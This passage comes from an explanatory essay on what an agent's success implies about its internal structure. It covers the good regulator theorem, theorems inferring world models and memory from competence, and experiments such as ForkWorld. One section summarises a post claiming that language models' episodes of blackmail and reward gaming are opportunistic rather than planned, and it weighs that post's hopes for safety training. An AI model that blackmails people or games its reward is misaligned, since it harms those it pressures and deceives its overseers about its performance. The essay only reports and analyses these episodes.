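The lookup table fails because there are always initial conditions that it doesn't list, and this can happen even if the environment doesn't grow. According to the post's footnotes, the proof also works for one finite environment with an ever larger set of goals, and a similar result holds for pushdown automata, which add a stack of unlimited size.

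#### How far two cycles are from a planner

The policy that heads for the opposite end of the room needs only two states, one for each end it might have read last. It satisfies the theorem without using a world model, comparing outcomes or remembering anything beyond its current position. It could be written as a two-entry list, "at the left end, go right" and "at the right end, go left". That list isn't a lookup table policy in the post's sense, because each entry applies to infinitely many histories.

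The theorem also shows less about internal structure than the post's title suggests. The post counts an automaton as unstructured if it behaves like some lookup table policy, however it works inside, so a planner that always ended up choosing the same action would qualify. The two cycles, like the minimal machine, describe what a behaviour requires of any finite automaton that produces it. *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* calls its result a long way from agent structure, and expresses the hope that stronger assumptions about the environments could force a policy to contain something like a world model, a search process or a representation of values.

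### Language models as tables of shallow circuits

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a sceptical view that language models approximate Block's table by relying on word statistics or a large collection of shallow rules of thumb. The models are too small to be such a table literally. GPT-3, a model from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, but its input could be up to 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of about 50,000, which allows more than 10^9,600 different inputs. It had far too few parameters to store a separate response for each input, so it must have treated many inputs alike.

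*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026), an unfinished draft, makes the looser behavioural claim that a model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contains sufficiently similar tasks. A typical model should then be far better at chess than at chess with slightly altered rules, whereas a typical person would be only somewhat better. The draft allows for success at a rare task that splits easily into common ones, such as multiplying two numbers and then naming the capital of Bolivia. But unless someone defines "sufficiently similar" beforehand, any success can count as evidence that the task was similar enough.

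The 2026 post *llms as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits* proposes that a language model contains a vast collection of small circuits, each able to do a limited computation and pass its result to others. The circuits would overlap in the same neurons, an arrangement called superposition, so a network could hold more of them than its width suggests. The proposal is meant to explain "capable behavior without apparent agent structure". Its author would have expected systems as capable as the language models of early 2026 to pursue goals ruthlessly, but thought they didn't.

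The argument for shallowness starts from how much a model can compute in sequence before it produces a token. In the largest version of GPT-3, multiplying by a matrix of width 12,288 takes 13 or 14 successive steps, because a circuit can add that many numbers by repeatedly summing them in pairs. The model performs a fixed number of such operations, so its depth is fixed. The post infers that whatever selects a circuit must be shallow too. Its evidence is an impression that models tend to try one strategy after another and seldom use the details of a failed attempt to build a better one. It interprets episodes of blackmail and of gaming a reward in the same way, as opportunistic moves that aren't part of a larger plan.

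The post draws a hopeful conclusion about safety from this. If there are fewer than a quadrillion circuits, which it calls an "extremely speculative" guess, training might check nearly all of them and weaken the harmful ones. It concedes that long chains of written reasoning allow far more sequential computation and that it hasn't worked out how they affect the argument. The observation behind the conclusion may also stop holding, since the post grants that models might already be turning into full agents, with the problems showing up by the end of 2026 or in the years after.

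Several commenters accepted the description but rejected the conclusions. One argued that the post greatly overestimates how much computation fits into superposition, because the limit is room for circuits in the weights, not room for information in the neurons. That commenter expected shorter circuits that run in series, with each circuit's output determining which runs next, and thought a large enough system of these could be very agentic. Another noted that simple logic gates can be combined into any program, so shallow parts don't imply a shallow whole. A third drew a comparison to human thought, in which crude mechanisms produce single thoughts that achieve much more in combination.

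The commenters also disputed how much information a model carries from one token to the next. The post treats the single token, which carries about ten bits, as a bottleneck that would hinder any general search. But a model can also use its internal results from earlier positions, provided they come from earlier layers. These give it far more than ten bits, although a chain of them can be no longer than the number of layers, around a hundred.

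The replies about combination seem stronger than the arguments they answer. A bound on depth limits what a model can compute before producing one token, but over a thousand tokens it can perform a thousand such computations, each depending on the last. If the model plans, the planning may lie in the order in which its circuits trigger one another, and checking each circuit separately would miss it.

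## World models inferred from success at goals of bounded depth

The robust policy in the rooms example needs only two states and no model of its surroundings. Cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, had already produced a much bolder claim about what success requires. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) observed that designers treated modelling a system as just one possible way to regulate it. They offered a theorem to show that the simplest of the most successful regulators always have the same structure as the systems they control (are isomorphic with them).

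### The good regulator theorem

The theorem involves three variables. A system is in some state S, a regulator sees S and takes an action R, and together these determine an outcome Z. For example, S might be the weather, R a choice between heating and cooling a house, and Z the temperature indoors. Conant and Ashby measured success by the entropy of the outcome,

H(Z) = −Σ P(z) log₂ P(z),

which is zero when the outcome is always the same and grows as outcomes become more varied. A regulator is good if it makes the entropy as low as possible and never randomises when a fixed choice would do as well. The theorem proves that a good regulator always takes the same action in the same state, so R is a deterministic function of S.

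Suppose hot and cold days are equally likely, and the house is comfortable if the regulator heats it on cold days and cools it on hot ones. If the regulator always heats on cold days but heats or cools with equal probability on hot days, the house is comfortable three days in four and stifling on the fourth, so the entropy of the outcome is 0.81 bits. Moving probability from a less likely outcome to a more likely one always lowers the entropy, so the regulator does better by cooling on every hot day, which reduces the entropy to zero.

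The general proof works the same way. If a regulator mixes two actions that lead from the same state to different outcomes, it can lower the entropy by always choosing the one whose outcome is more common overall. An optimal regulator can therefore mix only actions that have the same outcome, and the ban on needless randomness excludes those mixtures too.

Harwood's post *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) points out that a constant policy can satisfy the theorem. In a sealed room whose temperature depends only on its heater, a regulator that heats the room every day produces the same temperature every day, so the temperature's entropy is zero. The regulator's action is a deterministic function of the weather, but the function is constant. Nobody could learn anything about the weather from the action, so it is hard to see how the regulator is a model of the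 weather.

The theorem also places no condition on which outcome the regulator achieves. Harwood repeats Daniel Scholten's example of a thermostat that counts as good because it reliably holds a room at 350°F. A commenter added that the theorem does not cover ordinary thermostats, because they measure the room's temperature, which is the outcome, rather than the disturbances that affect it.

According to *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025), critics of Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem have complained that it defines "model" and "goodness" loosely and that its proof doesn't clearly establish its main claim. John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* restates what Conant and Ashby did prove. An optimal regulator without needless noise behaves as if it first reconstructs the system's state and then chooses its action from that state, but this doesn't imply that it actually reconstructs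 the state.

### Harwood's generalisation

The original theorem assumes that the regulator sees the whole state S, and that S and the regulator's action R fully determine the outcome. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (Harwood, 2025) removes both assumptions. The regulator sees an observation X, which may leave S uncertain, and the outcome can be partly random given S and R.

Harwood proves that a good regulator is still deterministic and that it takes the same action after any two observations that give the same probabilities for S. If a falling barometer and a westerly wind each mean an 80% chance of a cold day, a good regulator takes the same action after either one.

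Wentworth had already proved a version for regulators that maximise expected utility, but he wasn't sure it held for entropy. A utility maximiser can choose the best action for each observation separately, but a regulator that minimises entropy can't, because outcomes that are predictable after each observation can still be unpredictable overall.

Harwood's proof varies how often the regulator takes one action rather than another after a single observation, and keeps its responses to all other observations fixed. The entropy is a concave function of that frequency, so it is lowest at one of the two extremes, where the regulator always takes the same action after that observation.

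This version doesn't exclude constant policies either, since a regulator may respond in the same way to different probabilities. Harwood calls all of these theorems behavioural rather than structural. They restrict which action can follow which observation, but not how the regulator produces that action.

### A theorem about competence

Jonathan Richens and three colleagues at Google DeepMind make a similar criticism of the good regulator theorem in *General agents contain world models*. They don't count a deterministic policy as meaningful evidence of a model, since it might assign the same action to every state. Their theorem assumes that an agent succeeds at many different goals, which a constant policy can't do.

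The assumed environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and the agent always sees the current state. The probability P of moving from state s to state s′ after action a never changes, and the agent can reach any state from any other. The agent's policy is deterministic and chooses each action based on the history and a given goal, which the observer knows.

A goal consists of sub-goals, each specifying some states or actions that must occur now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can put sub-goals in order and offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be either to complete a fixed sequence of repairs or to find an engineer and raise the alarm. The goal's depth n is the number of sub-goals in its longest alternative.

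The theorem requires the agent to succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible policy on every goal up to depth n, from every possible starting state. If the best policy would achieve a goal 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, the agent must achieve it at least 60% of the time. The agent doesn't have to hold consistent beliefs or maximise expected utility.

A world model in this theorem is a set of estimates P̂ of the transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy determines such estimates, with errors no larger than

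|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The error shrinks as the goals get deeper or the failure rate falls. For any fixed δ below 1, it approaches zero as n grows, so even an agent that often fails determines an accurate model if the same δ holds for deep enough goals. An agent with δ = 0.9 needs goals about ten times as deep as a perfect agent does for the same error bound.

### Reading a probability from a choice of bets

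The proof gives an algorithm for finding P, in which the observer in effect offers the agent a choice between two bets. Both bets require the agent to visit s and take action a there N times. It wins the first bet if at most k of those visits lead to s′, and the second if more than k do. The agent must choose a bet through its opening action, which is a for the first bet and some other action, b, for the second. The observer records that action, resets the agent and repeats the offer with a different k.

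If P is 0.3 and there are 100 visits, the number that lead to s′ follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 30. An optimal agent chooses whichever bet is likelier to win:

| k | Chance of at most k | Chance of more than k | First action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 37.7% | 62.3% | b |
| 29 | 46.2% | 53.8% | b |
| 30 | 54.9% | 45.1% | a |
| 31 | 63.3% | 36.7% | a |

The agent switches at k = 30, which is the median of the distribution. Dividing by the number of visits gives an estimate of 0.30. (For nearly perfect agents, Richens and colleagues subtract a half first, which gives 0.295.)

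An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late. With δ = 0.5, it can take the worse bet whenever that bet's chance of winning is at least half the better one's. It could choose either action for any k from 28 to 31, but it must choose b for smaller k and a for larger k. It therefore first switches to a at some k from 28 to 32.

These goals have depth 2N + 1, with one sub-goal for the opening action and two for each of the N visits. A depth of 101 allows 50 visits. With P = 0.3, the bound at that depth is about 0.065 for δ = 0 and 0.092 for δ = 0.5. The 100 visits in the table require a depth of 201, where the bounds are about 0.046 and 0.065 respectively.

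When δ is zero, the bound is the standard deviation of the proportion of visits that lead to s′, √(P(1 − P)/N). This follows because the median of any distribution lies within one standard deviation of its mean. For a binomial distribution, the median count is within 1 of the mean count, so a perfect agent's error shrinks in proportion to 1/n. A small failure rate δ adds an error proportional to δ/√n.

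The algorithm can miss rare transitions. Suppose a machine breaks down with probability 0.001 each time the agent uses it. There is a 95% chance of no breakdown in 50 uses, so the agent always bets on "at most 0" breakdowns. An optimal agent would make the same choices for any breakdown probability up to about 1.4%, so the algorithm would estimate all of these probabilities as zero. For the machine here, the absolute error is only 0.001, but the relative error is 100%. Richens and colleagues accept that agents with limited goal depth need not learn every low-probability transition. This gap could matter a great deal if the rare event is a disaster.

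### Why next-step goals are not enough

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal at every goal about the next state even if no bounds on the transition probabilities can be inferred from its policy. Each of these goals specifies a set of target states, and the agent has to be in one of them right after its first action. To be optimal, it only needs to know which action is most likely to achieve this.

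The proof uses environments in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state, not on the agent's action. Every policy is then optimal for next-step goals, whether a particular transition has probability 0.01 or 0.99, so an observer cannot tell from the agent's behaviour which value is correct.

If an optimal agent picks a over b to reach s′, then a is at least as likely as b to lead there, but this ranking doesn't show whether the probabilities are 2% and 1% or 90% and 80%. The agent's choice of bets gives information about the probabilities themselves because it compares different outcomes of the same action. Even a single visit, which takes a depth of three, shows whether P is above or below one half.

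### The experiment

To test the method, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five states. Each agent learned a model from a random walk of 500 to 10,000 steps and then used the model to plan. The researchers trained ten agents for each walk length and averaged the results.

They used a simpler version of the algorithm that gives the agent a choice between two unbroken sequences. One sequence might require ten visits that all lead to s′, and the other k visits that all lead elsewhere. The value of k at which the agent switches its choice gives an equation for P.

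With a maximum depth of 10, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.171 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.066 for those trained on 10,000. For the agents trained on 10,000 steps, raising the depth to 50 cut the error to 0.034, and raising it to 600 cut it only to 0.031. Deeper goals let the observer estimate the agent's model more precisely but can't correct mistakes in that model, which probably explains why the error fell so little beyond depth 50.

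Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any agent. The average error nevertheless fell roughly as 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which an agent kept its average failure rate to 4%. The method can therefore work well even when the theorem's conditions are not met, at least in a small environment.

The experiment is weaker evidence that competence produces world models, because all of the agents were built with one. They chose their first action by comparing powers of the estimated probability, and the algorithm then solved for that probability. A test on agents trained without an explicit model would be stronger evidence.

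### Random agents

The original theorem covers only deterministic agents that see the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to stochastic agents, provided δ is less than one half.

This limit arises because an agent can choose between the bets with a fair coin. Exactly one of the two conditions will hold, so their chances add up to 1, and the coin gives the agent a one-half chance of success. The better bet can't have a chance above 1, so the agent's failure rate is never more than one half, although its choices carry no information about P. A deterministic agent with the same failure rate has to commit to one bet, which is why the original theorem gives a useful bound at δ = 0.5.

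With δ below one half, the agent must favour the better bet once the gap between them is wide enough. For δ = 0.2, it must choose the better bet more than half the time if that bet's chance of winning is above 62.5%. The observer looks for the k at which the more probable first action changes from b to a. The estimate has an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P)L / N ) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = ln( 2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ) ).

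For P = 0.3, 50 visits and δ = 0.4, this comes to about 0.17, twice the bound for a deterministic agent. The formula also assumes that the observer knows the exact probability of each first action. In practice, the observer would have to repeat each offer many times, especially near the switch, where the agent may choose a and b almost equally often.

### Agents that cannot see the state

Cifuentes also proves that the same bound holds when the agent has only partial information about the state. Surprisingly, it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent.

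Once the agent has chosen a bet, winning it takes no skill. There is no deadline, so an agent that moves at random will eventually visit s and take action a there N times, with the same chance of success as an agent that goes straight back after each visit. Only the opening action, which chooses the bet, matters. To choose well, as Cifuentes notes, the agent needs only the arithmetic to work out which bet is more likely to win when it moves at random.

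The goals in the proof test the agent's knowledge of a single probability, even when they have 201 sub-goals. Greater depth makes the test more precise, much as a larger sample would, but doesn't make the agent plan any further ahead. Some other goals of that depth would severely test long-range planning.

Cifuentes gives two reasons for caution about the result. The goals refer to true states, so an agent may reach a goal without knowing it. If they referred to observations instead, an agent that always saw the same thing could be optimal without knowing any transition probabilities. And if reaching a goal more slowly counted for less, moving at random would no longer be optimal and the theorem might fail.

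### A smaller set of goals

The goals in the original proof are also very long, because the two bets divide every possible sequence of outcomes between the agent's alternatives, and 100 visits have 2^100 possible sequences. Cifuentes shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough. In these goals, as in those used in the experiment, the agent chooses between unbroken sequences, such as r visits that all lead to s′ and 100 visits that all lead elsewhere.

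If P is 0.3, an optimal agent prefers the first alternative for r up to 29 and the second from r = 30. From this switch, the observer can infer that P lies between about 0.297 and 0.302. In general, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n. For a perfect agent, this rate is no better than the original method's, but for an agent with a fixed failure rate it improves on 1/√n. Each extra visit that has to lead to s′ multiplies the chance of success by 0.3, so a tolerance of a factor of two can't move the switching point far.

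The drawback is that the agent almost never succeeds. The chance that 100 visits in a row all lead elsewhere is 0.7^100, about 3 in 10^16. Someone who knows the environment can calculate whether the agent picked the better alternative, but nobody could measure its failure rate by counting successes. With the original bets, the better choice always wins at least half the time, so an observer could hope to see the agent succeed.

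### What the observer has to see

In all of these results, the evidence is a set of first actions, each from a separate run with a different goal. The environment in the experiment has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 possible transitions. With 100 visits per goal, a binary search over k takes about seven runs per transition, or about 14,000 runs in total, and the observer only has to watch the first step of each.

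One long run reveals much less about what the agent knows. If an optimal agent accepts the bet on "at most 30", the observer learns only that P is no more than about 0.31. The observer can keep watching and count how often a leads to s′, but those counts come from the environment and would be just as good if the agent knew nothing. The first action is evidence of the agent's knowledge because the agent takes it before the run has revealed any transitions.

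The theorem's premise is harder to check than its conclusion. The failure rate compares the agent with the best possible policy, whose chance of success depends on P, the probabilities the observer wants to find. The observer can instead bound the failure rate by measuring how often the agent succeeds, since an agent that succeeds half the time can't have a failure rate above one half. But this requires many complete runs, and the observer could estimate P from the same runs by counting.

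A cap on run length also undermines the theorem. Each visit takes at least one step, so a run of 50 steps can't contain 100 visits. The best chance of winning either bet is then zero, so every policy meets the bound, even one that always takes the same action. With a longer cap, the bets may be winnable, but the agent has to return to s quickly, and its first action may affect how long that takes. The binomial calculation is then only approximate unless the cap is much longer than the agent usually needs.

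### Information and mechanism

A lookup table can meet the theorem's conditions. Someone who knows the environment could build one by listing, for every goal of depth n, the best first action and the best action after every history up to some large length. Successful runs longer than that are rare, so a large enough table can achieve any failure rate above zero. If the table's first actions match a planner's, the algorithm recovers the same probabilities from both.

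Richens and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They say the theorem proves that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan, and they make no claim about what the agent knows. But they also conclude that no model-free path leads to general agents, which they direct against Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour needs no explicit representation of the world. The theorem supports their conclusion only if "model" means information that someone could extract from the policy. Brooks could accept that a competent policy contains such information and still deny that the agent consults a representation when it acts.

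The algorithm is the same for every environment and receives only the agent's choices, so the information about the probabilities must come from the agent. This is an advance on the good regulator theorem, which a policy with no information about its environment can satisfy. But Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* had already warned that "behavior equivalence gets no credit" as a solution, and gave the good regulator theorem as an example. By that standard, the newer theorem doesn't solve the agent structure problem either.

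A limit on storage gives some reason to expect an agent to store something like a model, though it doesn't show that the agent uses it to predict the results of its actions. For each transition, the table's first actions are all b up to some k and a from there on. With 100 visits, the experiment's environment would need 200,000 of these entries, or 25 kilobytes. An agent short of space could store only the 2,000 switching points, which are little more than the transition probabilities in another form.

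Part of the disagreement is about what "world model" means. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that people use the term for everything from learned simulators to video generators, and that even a policy can count as implicitly containing a world model. Zhu's own definition covers anything an agent has learned about how its surroundings are arranged, what condition they are in or how they change, provided it helps the agent to understand, predict or decide. The theorem's definition is stricter about content, because it requires estimates of the transition probabilities, but it doesn't require the agent to represent them in any particular form.

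The algorithm recovers the probabilities of the real environment, which may differ from what the agent believes. Richens and colleagues show that a small change to the assumptions gives the agent's own model instead. They assume that the agent has a model, accurate or not, and chooses actions that are nearly optimal according to it. If the agent wrongly takes P to be 0.4, an optimal choice according to its model is to switch at k = 40, and the algorithm returns 0.4. Because this version assumes that the agent has a model, it infers only what the model contains.

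The theorem can also fail to detect knowledge that an agent has. An agent with an accurate model may plan so badly that it fails at many goals, in which case the bound guarantees nothing. Looking inside the agent might still reveal the model.

Transition probabilities can also leave out causal information. If two features of the environment change within the same step, the probabilities generally don't show which one influenced the other. Richens and Everitt showed in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to a wide enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. Combining the two results, Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

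An agent can encode all 2,000 probabilities in its policy and still need almost no memory during a run. After its first action, it can win its bet by following a fixed rule that depends only on the environment's current state, so the minimal machine for any one of these goals needs at most two states, one for the first step and one for the rest. The information about the environment lies in how the first action varies with the goal. The agent can have all of this information before the run begins, because the transition probabilities never change.

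## What success forces an agent to remember

Some of the information an agent needs appears only during the run. Suppose a robot sees an arrow at the start of a corridor, walks L steps and comes to a fork. A coin toss decides whether the arrow points left or right, and the reward is down the branch it points to. The corridor and the fork look the same in every run, so nothing the robot sees at the fork shows which way the arrow pointed.

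### The corridor and the fork

A robot that guesses turns the right way half the time, and has only a one in 1,024 chance of doing so in ten runs out of ten. A better record is evidence that information about the arrow has reached the fork. If the robot turns correctly with probability p, the amount of information is at least

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is a full bit for a robot that never makes a mistake, 0.53 bits at 90% and 0.19 bits at 75%.

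If the run stops after L steps or fewer, the robot never makes its choice. A robot that remembers the arrow, one that has forgotten it and one that never looked will all have walked straight ahead. A history that begins with a left arrow may not be equivalent to one that begins with a right arrow, but the run is too short to include the continuation that separates them.

Whether a longer corridor requires more memory depends on whether the fork looks different from the rest of the corridor. If it does, two internal states are enough for any L, one for each direction of the arrow. If it looks the same, the robot must also count its steps and needs 2L states. A robot that succeeds in one corridor may also fail in a longer one. For example, a robot that keeps only its last 21 observations always succeeds when L is 20 but has to guess when L is 21.

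### Memory outside the agent

Now suppose the corridor has two lanes. A robot with a single internal state can step into the lane on the arrow's side, walk straight ahead, and take the branch on that side. It always turns correctly because its position stores the arrow's direction. In a corridor with one lane, it could chalk an L or an R on the floor at every step, copying the mark from the previous tile.

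Success at the fork therefore shows that the information was stored somewhere, but not necessarily in the robot. An observer can test whether the robot relies on its lane by moving it into the other lane halfway along, much as showing the parity agent false answers reveals where it keeps the parity. If the robot then takes the wrong branch, it was relying on its lane. If it still takes the correct branch, it has another record, either inside itself or elsewhere in the corridor.

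Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) give a formal account of such records in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*. They define an artifact as an observation that guarantees some other observation came earlier. If a reader folds down the corner of a page whenever she stops, she can tell from a folded page that she has seen it unfolded. They prove that a history containing an artifact can lose at least one observation without losing any information about the next observation. The left lane is an artifact of the left arrow only if the robot sticks to its rule, since wandering between lanes would break the guarantee.

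Martin and colleagues measure how much an agent relies on artifacts by comparing its performance with that of similar agents in a copy of the environment where noise has removed the guarantees. An agent externalises memory if agents of the same design, with no more capacity, do worse in the copy. In their experiments, simple learning agents searched for a goal on a 13 × 13 grid using noisy images of the cells around them. An agent with 16 adjustable weights per action that could see the shortest path earned more reward than one with 64 that saw no path. An agent's own fading trail also seemed to help, but the evidence that it replaced internal capacity was statistically significant at only one of the sizes tested.

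Capacity here means the number of weights an agent can learn, which is different from what it retains during a run. All the agents chose their actions from the current observation alone. Fixed landmarks also reduced the number of weights needed in three comparisons, although landmarks hold no record of where an agent has been. Most of these results therefore show that helpful surroundings allow a simpler policy. The fading trail is closest to the chalk marks, because the agent writes the record it later reads.

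### A theorem about memory

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka et al., 2026) proves a general version of the corridor inference. Each run takes place in one of several environments, called domains, and the agent isn't told which. The agent sees the current state and knows its goal. Its memory can be any function of its history, but its actions may depend on the history only through that memory.

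The theorem concerns two domains that demand different actions in the same state. In each domain, any policy close enough to optimal must reach that state at some particular time, no later than step T, with probability at least ρ. The good actions there in one domain must have no overlap with the good actions in the other, and a bad action must lower the expected value of what follows by at least g. A reward k steps ahead counts γ^k times as much as an immediate one, where γ is a discount factor below 1. If the agent's expected value falls short of the best possible by less than

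½ργ^T g

for every goal and in every domain, then its memory in the shared state must have a different probability distribution in the two domains.

The corridor fits these conditions if the domain determines both the arrow and the branch with the reward. Suppose the agent's memory at the fork had the same distribution in both domains. The agent would then turn left equally often in both, so its chances of a wrong turn in the two domains would add up to at least 1, and in at least one domain it would go wrong at least half the time. Each wrong turn reduces the reward by g, the agent reaches the fork with probability at least ρ, and discounting multiplies the loss by at least γ^T. The agent would therefore fall short by at least ½ργ^T g in that domain.

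With ρ = 1, γ = 0.9, T = 20 and g = 1, the threshold is ½ × 0.9^20, or about 0.061. It shrinks quickly as the fork moves further away, unless γ is close to 1:

| Steps to the fork (T) | Threshold, γ = 0.9 | Threshold, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.295 | 0.475 |
| 20 | 0.061 | 0.409 |
| 50 | 0.0026 | 0.303 |
| 100 | 0.000013 | 0.183 |

For a later fork, the agent must therefore come closer to the optimal value before we can infer anything about its memory. If the only reward is at the fork, the agent just has to beat guessing, because the best possible value is γ^T and a robot that guesses gets half of that. But if the agent also earns an immediate reward of 1 that requires no memory, then with γ = 0.9 and a fork at step 50, a robot that forgets the arrow still achieves 99.7% of the best possible value. A high overall score would then be poor evidence of memory, and the number of correct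 turns at the fork would be better evidence.

The theorem also gives a lower bound on how different the two distributions must be. If the agent in the T = 20 example falls short by 0.01 and the two domains are equally likely, someone who knew both distributions could identify the domain at least 92% of the time by reading the agent's memory at the fork.

The theorem's requirement of a shared state excludes the two-lane robot, which arrives at the fork in a different position for each arrow. Two successful policies can reach the fork in different lanes, so there is no single state that every near-optimal policy must reach. The theorem also doesn't apply when the agent can see chalk marks at the fork. Applying it therefore requires a complete account of what the agent observes, because information attributed to the agent's memory could be stored in an overlooked mark.

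Yamin and colleagues contrast their setting with that of Richens and colleagues, whose agents know which task they face. In Yamin and colleagues' setting, the agent isn't told the domain, so it has to work it out during the run and remember it. The theorem doesn't specify how, so an agent could keep one bit or a transcript of everything it has seen.

### From memory to a local world model

An agent can remember which domain it is in without having a model of how that domain works. A robot that stores "go left" might store nothing about what lies down either branch. To infer a world model from the agent's memory, Yamin and colleagues add an assumption about what can be predicted from that memory.

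Probe goals test what happens after a single action. For example, a probe might give a reward of 1 if the next state is s′ and 0 otherwise, so the value of taking action a under this probe is the probability that a leads to s′. The second theorem assumes that some function can calculate the value of every action under every probe from the agent's memory, with an error of at most ε. If the probes cover every distinction of interest, the theorem shows that someone could recover the probabilities of the next state from the memory with an error of at most 2ε. If the probes cover those distinctions only approximately, the bound increases by twice the approximation error. The recovered probabilities describe only the agent's current situation, not the whole environment.

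The second theorem assumes that the agent's memory can predict the value of goals such as "reach s′ next". A memory that can do this already contains the probability of reaching s′. Succeeding at such goals is much easier, since an agent can pick the best action without knowing how likely it is to work, as Richens and colleagues showed. Unlike the first theorem, which infers something about memory from success, the second starts from an assumption about memory, so an observer who sees only successful behaviour can't tell whether it applies.

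### The ForkWorld experiment

Yamin and colleagues tested their ideas in ForkWorld, a small grid in which a corridor leads to a fork with an upper and a lower arm. The agent knows which end it should reach. In half the runs, a hidden change swaps the effects of its "up" and "down" actions. Nothing in the corridor reveals the swap, so the agent can discover it only by entering an arm and seeing which way it went. If it enters the wrong arm, it can turn back, but the run ends after 50 steps.

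The researchers trained six kinds of agent for 5,000 runs each and repeated the training eight times. Two of the agents, called oracles, received the hidden domain as part of their input.

| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No memory | 19% |
| Last three observations and last two actions | 88% |
| Recurrent network, observations only | 75% |
| Recurrent network, observations and actions | 78% |
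| Oracle without memory | 100% |
| Oracle with recurrent network | 78% |

The recurrent oracle had all the information it needed and still failed in more than a fifth of its runs, so some of the recurrent agents' failures probably came from the difficulty of training them. The agent with a window of three observations did well because entering the wrong arm and returning takes only two steps. The same agent could not solve the corridor with the arrow if L were 20.

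Yamin and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to guess the domain from the internal numbers of the four agents that didn't receive it as input. When an agent first reached the fork, the classifier did no better than chance. On later visits, it was right at least 97% of the time for the agents with memory and half the time for the agent without. A second network tried to predict the next state from the same internal numbers and the agent's action. For the recurrent agent that received only observations, this network was wrong in 17% of cases at the fork, compared with 46% for a predictor that always named the most common next state. For the agent without memory, the network and the predictor were both wrong in 28% of cases.

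These results fit the idea that success depends on memory, but they don't test the first theorem's guarantee. At the first visit, an agent that doesn't receive the domain as input has no evidence about it, so its memory can't differ between domains. The theorem therefore implies that no such agent can come close enough to optimal in ForkWorld for the guarantee to apply, because agents are compared with a policy that never takes a wrong step. The later visits, where the memories differed, happen only after the agent has made a mistake or turned back.

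Yamin and colleagues also claim that an agent without memory can't succeed more than half the time. That is true if it always takes the same action in the same cell, as the trained agent did when they evaluated it. A memoryless agent that randomises can do better, given enough time, because its position in an arm partly records what its earlier actions did. Suppose its goal is the upper end, and it chooses "up" over "down" with probability 10% at the fork, 99% one cell below the fork, 10% two cells below it and 50% in the cells above it. Without a time limit, this agent reaches the correct end about 80% of the time with normal controls and 77% with swapped ones.

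### Counting the steps that remain

Sometimes an agent needs to know the time. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes a game where the agent can stay put for no reward or jump for a reward of 1. After it jumps, it loses 1 at every remaining step. If the game lasts ten steps, the best plan is to stay put for nine and jump at the tenth, which earns 1. Jumping at step eight earns 1 and then loses 2. An agent that follows the same rule at every step can do no better than stay put and earn nothing.

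An agent that can't see a clock needs at least ten internal states to earn the full reward. The only evidence for these states is its final action. An observer who stopped watching after nine steps would have seen the agent stay every time, which takes only one state. If the agent's observations include the time remaining, as Pardo and colleagues recommend, one state is enough for perfect play because the agent doesn't have to count steps itself.

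They found similar behaviour in a simulated one-legged robot that earned rewards for moving forward. When it received the time remaining as an input, it learned to hop and then, near the end of the run, to throw itself forward and fall. An observer who saw only the earlier steps would have had no warning of the fall, and such a robot would be useless for a longer journey.

When the last step is known, the best action can depend on how many steps are left, and *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that an agent that ignores the time can do much worse. But Ronald Howard showed in 1960 that some fixed rule from states to actions is optimal when the problem has no end, each step of delay reduces a reward's value by a constant factor, and the agent always sees the full state. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) explains that an infinite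 number of steps always remains, so the best action in a given state is the same at every stage.

Discounting is also equivalent to a constant risk that the run will end. With γ = 0.9, the run has a 10% chance of stopping after each step and lasts ten steps on average, a length that *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) calls the effective horizon. However long the run has lasted, an average of ten steps remain, so the agent gains nothing by counting steps.

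An optimal agent may still change its rule over time, perhaps by alternating between two equally good actions. But *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the rule it uses at any one step would also be optimal if applied at every step. So in these problems, even perfect performance over unlimited runs doesn't show that an agent has memory. Hiding part of the state, such as the arrow in the corridor, is enough to change this.

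### Repeated games with a known end

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other loses 1. *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein, 1986) uses these payoffs.

Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It needs two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting. A player that cooperates until round T and then defects needs T states, because it has to count the rounds. These counts are for Moore machines, the usual choice in game theory. Against an opponent who always cooperates, tit-for-tat and the player that defects in round T behave identically for the first T − 1 rounds.

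An observer who plays the game can defect early and see whether the other player retaliates. This distinguishes tit-for-tat from a player that only counts rounds. But it wouldn't reveal a player that follows tit-for-tat until round T and then defects whatever has happened. Such a player needs roughly 2T states.

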